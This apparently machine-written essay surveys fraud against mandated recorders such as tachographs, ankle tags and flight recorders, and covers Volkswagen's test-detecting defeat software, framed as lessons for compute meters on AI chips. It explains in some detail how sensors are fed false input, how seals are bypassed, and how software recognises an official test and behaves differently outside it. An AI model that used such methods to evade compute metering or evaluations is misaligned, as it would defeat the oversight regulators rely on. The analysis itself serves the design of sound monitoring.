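# Fraud against tachographs, smart meters and other mandated recorders, and what it suggests for compute meters

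## What mandated recorders do and what tamper-evident means

A mandated recorder is a device that law or regulation requires an operator to carry and that records the operator's conduct or consumption. Trucks carry tachographs, which log speed and working hours. Homes have electricity meters, ships have tracking transponders and aircraft have flight recorders. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the operator holds the recorder and often wants it to show different readings. Owners of AI chips would be in the same position under proposals for compute meters, which are devices or chip functions that record how much computation a chip performs.

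Sealed recorders are older than the laws that now require them. According to Ross Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents using a sealed counter of engine revolutions, which his inspectors read periodically to bill customers for royalties. One such counter survives from 1775–1785. The Science Museum Group's *Watt's engine counter and framed diagram* describes a locked box on the engine's beam, with a pendulum inside that drove counting wheels. It counted strokes rather than revolutions, because the pumping engines of the Cornish mines rocked a beam up and down.

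Watt used the count to calculate his charge. *Engine Dues*, an account of what he and his partner Matthew Boulton charged, works through the formula for the engine at the Hallamanin mine. Watt estimated the coal that a Newcomen engine, the older design, would have burned doing the same job nonstop for 30 days, which is 259,200 strokes at six strokes a minute. He scaled the estimate in proportion to the strokes the counter recorded, subtracted the coal his own engine used, and claimed a third of the value of the difference, so every stroke the counter missed lowered the bill. For the Hallamanin engine, the charge works out at very roughly £65 a year.

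Disputes could start without anyone forcing the counter's lock. The mine owners reportedly objected that it counted a short stroke the same as a full one, which is a complaint about what the device measured. Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt* also describes customers tempted to evade the payments due under Watt's tables and partners who suspected that they had. Within a few years, a flat fee replaced the counter, which was the first well-known royalty meter. Boulton pressed for the change, and Watt reluctantly accepted £2,500 a year for five engines at the Wheal Virgin mine. Suspicion was only part of the reason, since the formula was also too complicated for the mine owners.

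### One record, from gearbox to inspector

A digital tachograph shows the path a record takes clearly, because each step has its own hardware. The physical event is the turning of a shaft in the gearbox as the truck moves. A motion sensor on the gearbox converts the rotation into electrical pulses. A cable, the link, carries the pulses to the recorder, which is the vehicle unit in the cab.

According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the tachograph's vehicle unit stores about 365 days of average use in its own memory, and the driver's personal smartcard stores about 28 working days. New data overwrite the oldest, so anything not downloaded in time is lost. The unit has a screen, a printer and a download port for reading the data. The inspector may be a police officer at the roadside, whose control card gives access to everything in the memory, or an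 official checking a haulier's files. Trucks registered since June 2019 also have a radio link that lets an officer read tachograph data while the vehicle is moving.

The inspector sees only the far end of this chain. If something goes wrong at the gearbox, every later step can work perfectly and still deliver a false record. Operators and their helpers have interfered at these points:

- Input: someone feeds the sensor or the cable a false signal, and a sound device records it.
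- Device: someone changes the calibration or the software, so that the device misreads a true signal.
- Stored record: someone edits or deletes the data after the device has written them.
- Silence: someone stops the device from recording at all, for instance by cutting its power.
- Intermediary: a fitter, workshop, inspector or meter reader whom the authorities trust with the recorder helps the operator cheat.

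Some fraud leaves the hardware alone, so seals and locks can't prevent it. In a survey of 1,060 tachograph convictions from the days of paper charts, Anderson found that about 70% of the offences involved no tampering and only exploited gaps in procedure. For example, drivers swapped trucks halfway so that their charts looked legal.

### Tamper-resistant and tamper-evident

Tamper-proof would mean that nobody can interfere with a device, whatever time and tools they have, so it is safest to treat the word as advertising. Tamper-resistant means that interference is difficult, as with a steel case. Tamper-evident means that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. For example, anyone with pliers can cut a thin wire closed with a lead seal, but it is harder to put it back so that it looks untouched.

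A wire and lead seal of this kind holds a tachograph's motion sensor in place on the gearbox. Loosening the sensor should break the wire. Anderson writes that bribed fitters have got round this by attaching the wire so that it slackened instead of snapping, which left no trace. Prosecutors also found it hard to prove who was responsible for a bad seal, because the authorities issued seals to workshops and not to individual fitters.

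A broken seal wire has no effect until somebody sees it. Approved workshops must check a digital tachograph at least once every two years. Between those checks, a broken seal is likely to be found only if an officer happens to stop the truck and examine the gearbox.

The operator then gets to explain. The driver's smartcard is a better example than the seal because there is a rough figure for innocent failures. Anderson estimates that static electricity destroys maybe 1% of cards a year. A driver whose card has failed may keep driving for 15 days while he waits for a replacement, signing printouts in the meantime, and he can exploit this by wrecking his card on purpose. Suppose 50 of 10,000 drivers do this in a year (the 50 is invented for illustration). Static would destroy about 100 other cards. An inspector who accused everyone with a dead card would be right one time in three, and no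 court should convict on that. A second dead card within the year would be much harder to explain away, which fits Anderson's remark that the trick is hard to prosecute when drivers use it occasionally.

Courts have met the same problem with the electronic ankle tags that monitor curfews. In Britain, GPS tags on several terrorism suspects broke off after about six months, and the authorities prosecuted the men for tampering. Three were acquitted after the government refused to let experts examine the evidence. When another case went to trial in 2014, the court had Anderson, a colleague and a research student wear the tags. The student's tag lasted several days. Anderson's came off when it caught on a radiator at home, and his colleague's came off after a game of football. The operating company maintained that the material did not suffer fatigue fractures, but a sliver from the broken part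 turned out to be a polycarbonate that does.

Anderson was working for the suspect's lawyers, so his account comes from one side, but the materials test does not depend on whose side he was on. The tag was tamper-evident in the sense that tampering would have broken it, but everyday use broke it too. Such damage is evidence of tampering only once somebody has measured how often it occurs without tampering. In an earlier case, over a shoplifter's curfew, the contractor dropped the prosecution after the defence asked for those false-alarm statistics and a tag to test.

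### Who gains from which error

Operators want different kinds of false readings. A truck driver wants the tachograph to miss some of his driving, so that he can work longer or go faster than the rules allow. A taxi driver wants the meter to show more miles or minutes than the trip took. A household gains if the electricity meter misses part of the current. A person selling a used car wants a lower total on the odometer. This is a different task, because the odometer may have counted every mile correctly for years before the seller decides to tamper with it.

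Whether a recorder reads too high or too low largely determines who, besides an inspector, is watching for the error. A taxi passenger pays the inflated fare when a meter over-records, and may know what the ride usually costs. When a tachograph fails to record two hours of driving, nobody in the cab is worse off, and the other road users put at risk by a tired driver have no way of noticing. Under Watt's arrangement, mine owners looked for too many strokes and his inspectors looked for too few, whereas only inspectors look for most modern under-recording.

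Direction also determines whether a cheat can gain from a recorder that stops working. A truck driver or an electricity thief can, but Anderson points out that somebody cheating a postage meter can't, because a broken meter prints no postage. Where missing records help the cheat, the rule for handling them matters as much as the seal. The 15-day grace period for a lost driver card is one such rule, and a stricter one would punish honest drivers whose cards had failed.

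Regulators can unnecessarily strengthen the motive to tamper with a recorder. In European trucks, the tachograph also drives the speed limiter, so a driver who only wants to go faster has a reason to tamper with the record of his hours as well. Anderson calls this a design error that is too entrenched to change easily.

### Flight recorders

Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, and the usual motive for falsifying records is mostly absent. An airline may fear liability after a crash, but it can't know in advance which flight's record it would want to falsify, and a false record of any other flight gains it nothing. When a recording is missing, the first explanations to consider are therefore lost power, damage and overwriting (a voice recorder keeps only the most recent stretch of sound), although a deliberately silenced recorder leaves much the same gap.

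SilkAir flight 185 is the hard case. On 19 December 1997 the Boeing 737, less than a year old, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Jakarta to Singapore when it dived into the Musi River in Sumatra, killing all 104 people aboard. The voice recorder had stopped at 16:05:15.6 local time and the data recorder at 16:11:33.7, more than six minutes later. Radar still showed the aircraft at cruising height about 35 seconds after that, and it then fell 15,500 feet in roughly half a minute.

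The physical evidence summarised in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Official Report Provides No Conclusions About Cause of SilkAir B-737's Fatal Plunge* (2001) narrows down why the voice recorder stopped but does not settle it. The manufacturer examined the unit and found it in working order. The electrical bus that powered it kept powering the data recorder after the voice recording ended. An overload would have tripped the circuit breaker with a distinctive sound, which is not on the tape. Cockpit noise would have masked the sound of someone pulling the breaker by hand. But divers never recovered the circuit-breaker panels, and they brought up too little wiring to rule out a broken wire.

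Six months before the crash, the captain had pulled a voice recorder's circuit breaker on the ground. He wanted to preserve a conversation with his first officer as evidence for a company inquiry, and he reset the breaker before the flight. SilkAir removed him as an instructor for this. The episode proves that he knew how to stop the recorder, but it is little evidence of why he would have done so in December, since the first time he was trying to keep a recording.

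Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which led the investigation, could not determine why the recorders stopped or why the aircraft dived. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part because the aircraft was American-built, disagreed in a letter that the Singapore High Court quotes in *Clarke Beryl Claire v SilkAir (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2001), a damages suit by relatives of the dead. The board said that intentional pilot action could explain the accident, that the captain was more likely than the other pilot to have pushed the nose down, and that the evidence "suggests that the cockpit voice recorder was intentionally disconnected". It made no such claim about the data recorder. Singapore's police investigated separately and found no evidence of a suicidal tendency or motive in any of the crew.

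Judged on the voice recorder alone, the Indonesian verdict looks defensible, because a pulled breaker and a broken wire both remained possible. The American case relied heavily on evidence of the dive, which came from outside the recorders. Checking a recorder's output, or lack of output, against independent evidence of the same activity is called reconciliation, and it has weaknesses too. Boeing, the American board and the radar's maker had each corrected the radar data, and one correction moved a point by about two and a half miles. Denis Howe, a retired professor of aircraft design who testified for SilkAir, argued that the corrected track had to be wrong because it implied that a 737 had flown faster than sound.

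The Indonesian committee asked the International Civil Aviation Organization's recorder panel to review why recorders stop in flight and, if necessary, propose changes to keep them running until the moment of an accident. Twenty-four years later, in December 2024, a Jeju Air flight crashed in South Korea, and its recorders hold nothing from the last minutes. Either a failed power supply or a pulled breaker could cause a gap like that, and the gap alone does not show which.

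## False signals from the sensor in truck tachographs

False input misrepresents the event a recorder should measure. The recorder itself is intact, so it passes any test of its own hardware. In a moving truck, the tachograph receives a signal indicating that the truck is parked or moving more slowly than it is.

According to Infostart's *Volt egy trükkös kapcsoló a kamion vezetőfülkéjében* (2026), Hungarian customs officers stopped a Latvian-registered truck at the Arnót weigh station in 2026, found it overweight and searched the cab. In a dashboard compartment they found a bundle of added cable connected to a toggle switch, so they had the driver do a test run around the car park. The truck's speed display showed its true speed throughout, while the tachograph recorded a rest period. The haulier paid 740,000 forints in fines the same day.

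Procedural fraud, such as borrowing another driver's card or swapping trucks halfway, produces a false record without any false signal. In November 2026, Austrian police stopped a driver working in a two-man crew. krone.at's *Truck Driver Also Posed as His Own Passenger* reports the allegation that he repeatedly took his card out of the tachograph after his turn at the wheel, travelled on as a passenger, then put the card back and entered a rest period by hand. The police counted 58 violations over 56 days, though the truck's sensor and tachograph were working properly.

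Someone can also alter the recorder so that it misreads a true signal. Later that month, Spain's Guardia Civil arrested two drivers after finding a reprogrammed tachograph, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026). The records showed no speeding, but the truck could reach 96.7 km/h where its limit was 90. The officers noticed that the device's settings differed from those at its last official check, and an authorised tachograph centre confirmed the tampering.

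Comparing settings does not reveal false input, because the settings and the driver's card can both be correct. Proving the fraud requires other evidence that the truck was moving.

### How pulses become working hours

EU rules limit how long drivers of trucks over 3.5 tonnes and buses carrying more than nine people may drive. A Czech inspector quoted in Novinky's *Srbský řidič kamionu jede, ale tachograf stojí. Inspekce zveřejnila video* gives the limits as four and a half hours at a stretch and nine hours a day. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) puts staff at 30–40% of a transport firm's operating costs, so a firm whose drivers ignore the limits can undercut one whose drivers respect them.

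Digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles in May 2006. A workshop calibrates the vehicle unit by entering, among other things, how many of the motion sensor's pulses correspond to a kilometre. If *p* pulses arrive per second and a kilometre produces *k* pulses, the speed in km/h is:

speed = 3,600 × *p* / *k*

If *k* is 8,000 pulses per kilometre, for example, a truck at 80 km/h produces about 178 pulses a second. If no pulses arrive, the formula gives a speed of zero even if the truck is moving. The unit then switches the driver's recorded activity from driving to other work, and the driver can select rest.

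The system uses four kinds of smartcard. Each driver may have only one driver card, and inspectors use a control card. A company card lets a haulier download its records and lock them against other companies. Approved fitters use a workshop card to calibrate the unit or connect a new sensor, which makes it the most useful card for a dishonest operator to obtain.

### The British convictions

In 1998, the British transport department asked Ross Anderson what would go wrong with the planned digital system. As background, his paper *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* breaks down by offence the 1,060 paper-chart convictions mentioned earlier, which the government's Vehicle Inspectorate had collected. Of these, 854 were against drivers and 206 against haulage operators.

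| Offence | Drivers | Haulage operators |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fraud without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Tampering with the power or pulse supply | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the tachograph itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices and similar | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

Supply tampering accounts for about 24% of the convictions in total, while *Monitoring and Metering* gives a figure of about 20%. Only some of this tampering involved false input. One of the two most common methods was to short the pulses to earth, which made a moving truck look stationary. The other was to replace the tachograph's fuse with a blown one, which stopped the recording and gave the driver an innocent explanation.

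The share for radio-controlled devices, under 1%, is the least trustworthy figure in the table. Police intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread, but officers could rarely find them. When an officer stopped a speeding truck and failed to find the device, courts were reluctant to convict because a sealed, apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted the radar reading.

Inspectors mostly found tampering through paperwork. Dundee and Southampton are about 800 km apart, so if a chart recorded only 600 km for the trip, inspectors had reason to look further. Convictions therefore over-represent frauds that leave contradictory documents, along with crude tricks that an alert officer can spot at the roadside.

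If radio-controlled devices are harder to catch than procedural frauds, conviction counts could greatly understate their share of fraud. Suppose inspectors caught one procedural fraud in ten but only one radio-controlled device in 200 (both rates are invented). The roughly 727 procedural convictions would then represent about 7,300 frauds, and the six device convictions would represent 1,200. Procedural frauds would outnumber devices by about six to one, compared with about 120 to one among convictions.

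Physical inspections also suggested more tampering than reached the courts. At certain hauliers linked to persistent offenders, 20–40% of vehicles showed signs of past interference, such as damaged seals, calibration faults and suspiciously loose wiring. That range may overstate fraud, since steam cleaning often destroys seals too.

More recent estimates are even less reliable because they are not based on counts. European police and inspection bodies told the European Commission informally that magnets and signal-altering devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences by 2011, and misuse of driver cards for around 40%. The 30% figure is at least close to the 24% for supply tampering in Britain, even though the countries and the equipment were different.

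### From a turning wire to encrypted pulses

The earliest tachographs took their input from a rotating wire cable, as old car speedometers did. This system was hard to cheat because jamming the odometer could strip gear teeth or shear the cable. Manufacturers then replaced the cable with a gearbox sensor that sent electrical pulses, and convictions for tampering with the supply to the tachograph rose tenfold.

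Tachographs were vulnerable because the sensor's plain pulses carried no proof of where they came from. Some offenders fitted a second sensor under the driver's seat, where nothing turned it, and a switch to choose between the two. At least one haulier had wired its whole fleet to interrupt the pulses on demand. A 1995 EU regulation introduced armoured cable, which made shorting the pulses less common. The change cost many millions of ecus (the euro's predecessor), partly because thousands of trucks in the supply chain already had the wrong cable.

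Armouring the cable did not stop the use of interruptors, devices spliced into the cable that drop some or all of the sensor's pulses. Anderson describes one disguised as a red plastic cylinder marked "Voltage Regulator — Made in Japan". The driver controlled it with a radio key fob. The first press lowered the indicated speed by 10%, the second by 20% and the third to zero, and a fourth restored the true reading. Fitters could hide interruptors almost anywhere in the wiring, and they put miniature versions inside the tachograph.

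The EU required the digital tachograph's sensor to encrypt its pulses. Getting a secret key into both the sensor and the vehicle unit was difficult because the fitter installing them might be working for the cheat. One supplier proposed using the same key in every sensor, but a single leak would have exposed them all. Another option was a telephone hotline for garages, but garage staff had previously abused such lines to get unlocking codes for stolen cars.

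The solution was pairing, which *Monitoring and Metering* compares to a duckling following the first moving thing it sees. A new vehicle unit accepts a secret key from the first sensor connected to it, then accepts signals only from that sensor. To replace the sensor, a fitter must use a workshop card to wipe the old key. The unit permanently logs each re-pairing, so repeated swaps should stand out. One model, however, logged re-pairings and power cuts with the same code, so anyone who had swapped a sensor could blame a power cut.

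Encryption was meant to stop the interruptor from working, since a device in the cable can't alter an encrypted signal without the key. It may not have fully succeeded. In 2011 the European Commission still listed devices inserted in the cable that turned the sensor's signal into a false one, but it didn't explain how they worked despite the encryption.

### Magnets and emulators

Encryption protects the pulses only after the sensor has produced them, so cheats began interfering at the point where the sensor detects the turning gear.

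A strong magnet near the sensor can stop it from detecting motion. The sensor then sends a signal indicating that the truck is stationary, encrypted with a valid key. By 2011, popular television programmes in the Netherlands, Italy and France had explained the trick. Some offenders also altered the sensor's circuitry.

An emulator gives the driver finer control. It is a box that holds the genuine sensor, removed from the gearbox, and uses electromagnets to imitate a turning gear. A substitute sensor measures the real motion and sends the signal to the box, which passes it on unchanged, reduces it or suppresses it, as the driver chooses. The genuine sensor encrypts whatever it detects. In effect, the interruptor had moved from the cable to the front of the sensor, where it could alter the signal before the sensor encrypted it.

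Removing the sensor from the gearbox should break its seal, so using an emulator also depends on poor seals. The EU had set no minimum standard for seals. Quality varied widely between countries, some seals were easy to forge, and fakes were on open sale. People also reportedly put seals on new devices that were exempt, to avoid fines from officers who didn't know about the exemption.

The EU first responded with *Commission Directive 2009/4/EC* (2009), which required member states to check for manipulation devices during inspections at the roadside and at company premises. It expressly covered devices that alter data "prior to encryption", as the emulator does. *Monitoring and Metering* presents this as a ban, but the directive only required checks and did not close any technical gap.

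The directive also required enforcement officers to have software that shows a vehicle's detailed speed profile before they inspect the equipment. The profile can reveal a switched signal because switching can produce a record of impossible driving. For example, a drop from 80 km/h to zero in one second would require braking at more than twice the acceleration of gravity, which no truck can do. An emulator that lowered the speed gradually would not leave this trace. The device is also difficult to find by eye at the roadside because the sensor is hard to reach, so officers often send trucks with suspicious profiles to a workshop.

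### A second source of motion data

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) introduced technical requirements to counter sensor tampering, and the main ones applied from 1 October 2012. New sensors had to be immune to magnetic fields or react to them so that the vehicle unit recorded a fault. The unit also had to check the sensor's signal against at least one independent source of motion data. The regulation left the choice of source open, so it could be a satellite receiver, the mobile phone network or another moving part of the vehicle.

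If a truck travels at 80 km/h for an hour with an emulator switched on, the sensor sends a correctly encrypted signal for a stationary vehicle, and the unit calculates a speed of zero. If the driver selects rest, a tachograph from 2006 records an hour of rest, although the truck covered 80 km, and the unit contains no other data that contradicts the record.

In a 2012 model, the second source indicates that the truck is moving while the sensor indicates that it is stationary. Once this contradiction has lasted for more than one uninterrupted minute, or about 1.3 km of driving, the unit must record a "vehicle motion conflict". It stores the start and end times, the numbers of any cards inserted, and how many similar events occurred that day. An inspector who reads the unit can see that the hour of rest is suspect.

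The conflict does not correct the record, which still shows an hour of rest. It also does not appear on the driver's card, because the regulation expressly kept these events off the cards. An inspector who checks only the card will miss it, as will one who stops the same driver in a different truck. The unit keeps the longest conflict from each of the last ten days on which one occurred, plus the five longest of the past year.

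Some conflicts between the satellite receiver and the gearbox sensor have innocent causes. When a truck is parked on a moving ferry, the receiver detects movement but the gearbox sensor does not. The driver can enter a ferry or train crossing in the tachograph, and the inspector can ask to see the ticket.

The compulsory check applied only when the sensor indicated zero speed, a narrower scope than its name suggests. If the sensor indicated 60 km/h and the truck was doing 80, the regulation allowed but did not require manufacturers to record a conflict. Leaving this optional is hard to defend, because the interruptors of the 1990s already offered partial reductions of this kind. A likely reason is that some second sources can show that a vehicle is moving without measuring how fast.

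The larger gap was the existing fleet, because the regulation did not require anyone to replace a working digital tachograph. At the end of 2010, about six million vehicles had tachographs, most of which still used paper charts. The European Commission expected its new rules to make manipulation more complicated but not impossible.

### Satellite positions

Digital tachographs had also removed a check that inspectors had relied on. With paper charts, drivers wrote down the places where their working day began and ended, so an inspector could compare the recorded distance with a map. With the first digital models, drivers entered only the country. Enforcement officers told the European Commission that this had made their work harder, and the Commission proposed recording positions by satellite instead.

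The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) led to the smart tachograph, compulsory in newly registered trucks since June 2019. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants' *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, written for inspectors under contract to the Commission, describes the device's features. The device records the truck's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. It also uses the satellite signal as its second source of motion data.

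For the truck in the example, start and end positions can show that the recorded distance is too short for the journey. The three-hourly positions are of limited help because they depend on driving time accumulated in the tachograph, so an hour of driving that the sensor has turned into rest presumably doesn't count towards the next one. The motion conflict is a more direct protection.

A satellite receiver is also a sensor that someone can feed false signals. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals. *Monitoring and Metering* discusses meaconing in connection with ankle tags. In this attack, a decoy retransmits signals received elsewhere, so the receiver calculates that location instead of its own. The 2019 tachograph model could not authenticate satellite signals.

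The second version of the smart tachograph, compulsory in newly registered trucks since 21 August 2023, was supposed to fix this with a signal from Europe's Galileo satellites that receivers can authenticate. The service wasn't operational in time, so the first units went on sale without it, and owners would have to visit a workshop later for the upgrade. Authentication should expose a fabricated satellite signal, but it can't restore a jammed one. A retransmitted signal is harder to detect because its contents are genuine, like those of the signal from a real sensor inside an emulator. Detecting it would take additional checks, for instance on timing.

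The second version also records border crossings automatically, and it stores the truck's position when the driver indicates that he is loading or unloading. An inspector can compare these extra positions with delivery notes or toll records. If the driver forgets or deliberately omits a loading or unloading entry, the tachograph doesn't store that position.

This time the EU required operators to replace tachographs in existing vehicles used on international routes. Paper-chart and first-generation digital tachographs had to be replaced by the end of 2024, and the 2019 model by 18 August 2025. The requirement was due to extend to vans over 2.5 tonnes on international routes, whatever their age, from 1 July 2026. Trucks that stay within one country had no such deadline, so they can lawfully keep older tachographs with the weaknesses described above.

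### How Anderson's predictions held up

Anderson revisited his 1998 predictions in 2007 and again in 2020. In *Monitoring and Metering*, he writes that by 2007 he had found them mostly correct, though some new tricks had surprised him. His assessment is fair, with some exceptions.

Anderson correctly warned in 1998 that the proposals did nothing about attacks on the sensor's seal, and the emulator exploited that weakness. He was also right that losing the record of where journeys began and ended would remove the main way of detecting tampering. The complaints from enforcement officers in 2011 are good evidence for the second point, because the officers had no stake in his forecast.

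Another prediction was that drivers who swapped trucks would find it easier to cheat while old and new systems coexisted, since a driver could record half his day on a paper chart and half on a card. The logic is sound, but his evidence is weak. He notes that about 20% of the fleet had digital tachographs by 2008, somewhat more than expected, and suggests that operators were installing them early because they made cheating easier. By the European Commission's figures, about 400,000 new vehicles a year needed one, or 1.6 million over four years. The actual number was "more than 1.5 million", which ordinary replacement is enough to explain.

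His most alarming prediction was that smartcards would be forged en masse and sold at ferry terminals and transport cafés. The 2020 account instead describes drivers who borrow genuine cards or obtain several by registering at addresses in different countries. The prototype he examined in 1998 appeared to rely on secrets shared by all the cards, so breaking one would have broken the system. He had recommended public-key cryptography, which avoids this problem, and digital signatures from tachographs were appearing in court by the time he looked again. The forecast may have failed partly because the design changed.

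Sources disagree on whether digital tachographs reduced fraud overall. The European Commission wrote in 2011 that police, inspectors and hauliers widely believed they had. Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* concludes that the change brought no improvement, citing officials who found the newer cheating devices harder to detect. Neither the Commission nor Anderson has comparative statistics, and both were judging their own earlier work. Experience with the sensor supports Anderson on the narrower point that encrypting the signal moved the fraud elsewhere without ending it.

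### Police cases from 2026

Drivers still use the old methods. On 28 May 2026, Greek traffic police arrested a 51-year-old truck driver at Ano Liosia, near Athens. zougla.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού για «πειραγμένο» ταχογράφο* (2026) reports that he had put a magnet on what the police called the motion valve, evidently the motion sensor. The magnet stopped the tachograph from recording his hours and disabled the speed limiter. The officers examined recording sheets, which suggests a paper-chart tachograph that the 2012 magnet rule would not have covered. Alpha TV's *Ελευσίνα* describes a nearly identical arrest at Elefsina, also of a 51-year-old.

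zougla.gr's *Αφίδνες* reports that police at Afidnes, north of Athens, found a device that the driver operated by remote control. The driver would have used it much like the key fob of 1998.

In February 2026, Czech police found tampering during a thorough check of a North Macedonian haulier's truck on the D1 motorway, and a specialist firm came to dismantle the device, according to iDNES.cz's *Policie vybírala u cizích řidičů kamionů mastné kauce pro různá porušení předpisů*. The police said deliberate interference with tachographs was common. At Třinec, near the Polish border, Czech inspectors caught a Serbian driver whose tachograph showed his truck as stationary while it was moving, Novinky reports. They chained up the truck until he paid a deposit.

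The Latvian truck at Arnót is the most informative of these cases, because an EU truck on an international route should by then have had the second-version smart tachograph. Either the haulier had missed the deadline, or the newest model was recording rest while the truck moved. The second possibility would not prove that the safeguards had failed, because a unit that detects a motion conflict keeps the false rest record and only adds a warning to its memory. The officers didn't need the warning, because they had found the switch and could watch the truck move.

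Arrests like these can't show how often drivers use such devices, because police publicise the striking cases and miss others. Even a search for manipulation can turn up other violations. In February 2026, Hungarian police raided the M5 motorway to find drivers who manipulated tachographs. Vezess' *Szétcsaptak a trükköző kamionosok között az M5-ösön* (2026) reports that they recorded 36 violations, and that the most serious was a procedural one in which two drivers had covered 253 km without a driver card in the tachograph.

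## Emissions controls defeated by carmakers and truck operators

Emissions controls may be rigged by the manufacturer itself, whereas in the tachograph cases someone tampered with an honestly built device later. Volkswagen cheated by test recognition. Software in its diesel cars detected the official laboratory test, ran the pollution controls properly during it, and weakened them on the road.

Truck operators who cheat buy a truck that meets the emissions limits, then pay someone to disable its exhaust treatment. Testing new trucks before they go on sale can't catch this. An inspector looking for signs of tampering would have missed Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars were exactly as the factory had built them.

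Most of the cheating concerns nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. Diesel engines produce them when combustion is hot and rich in oxygen. Exhaust gas recirculation reduces NOx by feeding some exhaust back into the engine, but this increases soot. A NOx trap stores the gases in a catalyst, and the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to purge it. Selective catalytic reduction injects a urea fluid, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, and someone has to keep refilling the tank.

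The engine computer controls all three. It also runs the on-board diagnostics, which store fault codes and light a dashboard warning when emissions equipment fails. The diagnostics are the mandated recorder here, and their weakness is that they depend on the same computer and sensors as the equipment they monitor.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers while its driver follows a published profile of speed against time. The American city cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Because the profile is published, any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

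*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) reconstructed Volkswagen's software and divided a defeat device into two parts. One part monitors the car for anything that rules out a test, and the other changes the engine's behaviour once a test has been ruled out. The safe default is to assume a test, because a car that mistakes a test for an ordinary drive may fail it, while the opposite mistake only makes the car run clean for a while.

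General Motors had used a much cruder way to distinguish tests from ordinary driving in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. When a driver switched it on, the software enriched the fuel mixture to fix a stalling problem, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

Volkswagen called its monitor the "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software put the car in its clean mode if temperatures and air pressure were within set ranges, which were so wide that almost any start qualified. Several events could end that mode. The most elaborate check, which first appears in software from May 2007, compared the distance the car had covered with the elapsed time.

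Later versions stored up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest distance *L* and the longest distance *U* that a car on a particular test could have covered by a given moment. If *d*(*s*) is the distance actually covered after *s* seconds, the car still fitted test *i* at time *t* as long as:

*Lᵢ*(*s*) ≤ *d*(*s*) ≤ *Uᵢ*(*s*) for every *s* up to *t*

The software switched to its road settings after the car had gone outside every pair of curves at least once. For example, a car driven for ten minutes at 120 km/h has covered 20 km, more than the entire FTP-75 cycle, so it can't be on that test.

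The road settings changed the fuel injection and could reduce exhaust gas recirculation. Less recirculation meant less soot, which put less strain on the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

Bosch made the engine computer and, as far as the researchers could tell, wrote all of its code. Carmakers then adjusted the settings for each model. The researchers examined 926 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in 406, but these counts don't show what share of cars had one. They got much of the documentation from websites where car-tuning enthusiasts trade it, and they could not fully guarantee that it was authentic. They did confirm that key parts matched the software, much of which came from Volkswagen's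 portal for repair shops.

They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. Its software purged the NOx trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test of the time took about 20 minutes. Such a timer works without recognising a test, as long as every test is short. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels detected tests or ran their controls only in the laboratory.

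### The road tests in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what European-designed diesels emitted on American roads. The award was worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three cars. The team fitted each car with a portable exhaust analyser and drove it over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

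| Car | NOx treatment | NOx on the road, relative to the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | NOx trap | 15–35 times | 0.022 g/km, below the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 5–20 times | 0.016 g/km, below the limit |
| C | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills | Not part of the laboratory tests |

The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as it had in the laboratory.

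The report rules out several innocent explanations. The road tests started with warm engines, so the extra pollution did not come from cold starts. All three cars had covered less than 15,000 miles, too little to wear out their catalysts. The team had also scanned each car for fault codes before choosing it and found none.

Hard driving is a better but incomplete explanation. All three cars did worst on hills, and car B met the limit when it cruised at 120 km/h on flat roads. Car C was clean on most routes but emitted ten times the limit on a mountain road. Hills don't explain why cars A and B exceeded the limit on every type of route when car C did not. The report did not accuse anyone of cheating, and it confined its conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens.

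The results prompted investigations by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB). In September 2015, about 16 months after the university's report, the agencies demanded an explanation and Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* adds that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. Even the 2015 models, which had improved urea systems, contained these settings. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, emissions on the road were up to 40 times the standard.

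The Volkswagen case involved about 590,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, a total of about $7,300 per vehicle. It pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

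### What counts as a defeat device

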